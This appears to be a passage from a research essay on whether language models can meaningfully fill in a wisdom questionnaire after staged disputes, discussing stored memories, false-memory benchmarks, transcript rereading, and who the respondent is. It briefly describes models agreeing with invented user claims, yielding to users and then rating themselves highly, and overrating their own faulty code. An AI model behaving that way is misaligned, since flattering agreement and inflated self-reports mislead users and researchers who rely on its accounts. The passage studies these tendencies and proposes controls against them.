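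### When only a stored memory remains

Weeks later, the transcript may no longer be in the context window, and the model may have only what the product has saved. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* suggests that such entries are mostly accurate. It examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users, 96 percent of them without an explicit request. A model compared the memories with the users' messages and rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. One weakly supported entry recorded that a user liked Nirvana, when the user had only asked for similar bands.

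The paper's headline figure, that 84 percent of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is less informative. It is based on how many of the words in an entry appear anywhere in the user's history, and a long history contains most common words.

The larger problem for a wisdom measure is that the store leaves out information the model would need to rate itself. The conversations in the study contained 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved a memory for about one message in eleven. The entries are also about the user. After the contract dispute, the store might record that the user is a tenant who worries about deposits, which may be accurate but would not help the model rate whether it had listened.

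The user could remind the model of the dispute, but models often accept false memories. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked assistants about invented events from a user's past that were not in the assistants' memory store. It scored them from 0, for going along with the invention, to 100, for fully resisting it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with each of four such systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 without one. These are older models, and the false memories concerned the user, not the assistant. Still, if a user says "last week you refused to listen to me", a model's agreement is poor evidence that it did. A researcher could include a few disputes that never happened and discard ratings from any model that accepts them.

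### Whether reading a log counts as remembering

If Marta had forgotten her argument and read about it in her diary, she would know what had happened but would not remember it. The same is arguably true of a model that reads a transcript of its disagreement. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) takes this view, arguing that a model generates each reply anew from the text it receives and keeps no inner representation between messages.

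*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game that fits this view, in which a model supposedly holds a secret choice among ten possibilities. When the transcript contained no choice, the model's later answers were spread across the ten. Once the transcript included a choice, the model assigned it a probability of about 99.9 percent. The paper cautions that this does not show that models cannot retain a hidden choice.

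The opposing view is that the transcript is more useful to the model than to any other reader. When the same model rereads the same text, it recomputes essentially the same internal states that produced its replies, whereas reading a diary doesn't return Marta's brain to the state it was in during the argument. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that a model can draw on such states when it explains an earlier message.

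That works only if the text is complete and the model is the same version. If the product has deleted the reasoning text or replaced the conversation with a summary, the model can't recompute its earlier states. The first control tests whether the recomputed states affect the ratings, whether or not we call them memory. If B predicts the reruns as well as A does, the recomputed states have not helped A.

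### Who the respondent is

"I" in the SWIS statements refers to Marta both during the argument and when she fills in the form. For a model, "I" could refer to at least three things.

The respondent could be the model, meaning the trained parameters. Many conversations use the same parameters at once, so a single dispute is only a small sample of how the model behaves. The respondent could also be the conversation in which the dispute took place, because no other conversation contains it. On that view, a new chat with the same model did not take part in the dispute, even if it is given the transcript.

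The third candidate is the product. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* points out that, when several models share a conversation, software outside them keeps the transcript, assigns turns and supplies each model's character description. If that software retrieves the wrong passages, the ratings may be poor even though the model reads what it receives correctly.

It is also unclear whether the assistant is more than a character that the model portrays. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift during post-training from simulating characters towards being an agent that acts as the assistant, partly because models are most certain when they process their own text in the default assistant role. However, this evidence is about how models predict words, and it is also compatible with a simulator trained far more on one role than on the others.

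Researchers can get useful data without resolving this, but the same model must take part in the dispute and answer the questionnaire. If the company replaces the model in between, the new version will be rating another model's transcript, as in the study's first control.

### Stakes, and how much a staged dispute resembles a quarrel

If the model had nothing to lose in the contract dispute, it needed no wisdom to stay calm. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) covers simulated price negotiations and includes a questionnaire with items on whether the negotiator lost face or acted on its own principles. *KODIS* uses the same item about face with human respondents, who have pride to lose. A model can also answer the item, but its answer doesn't show that it had anything at stake.

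However, models behave in some ways as if they had a stake. They stick to their earlier answers and rate their own faulty code too highly, which are habits that intellectual humility is supposed to correct. This may be enough for a researcher who is interested only in conduct, but not for one who thinks that wisdom involves mastering fear or anger.

Opinions also differ on whether disputes between models resemble human ones. Psychologists stage disputes between people too, as *KODIS* shows, so staging is not itself the problem. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, models generally negotiate in human-like ways, but different processes can produce similar outcomes. This is a limitation for the SWIS, whose questions are about how respondents thought rather than what they agreed on.

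Models tend to go along with users, so in a dispute with a user, a model may give way at the first objection and then rate itself highly for seeking a compromise. The researcher can guard against this by making the user wrong in half of the staged disputes. In those disputes, a model that checked for its own mistake and found none would have to keep its position while still addressing the user's concern.
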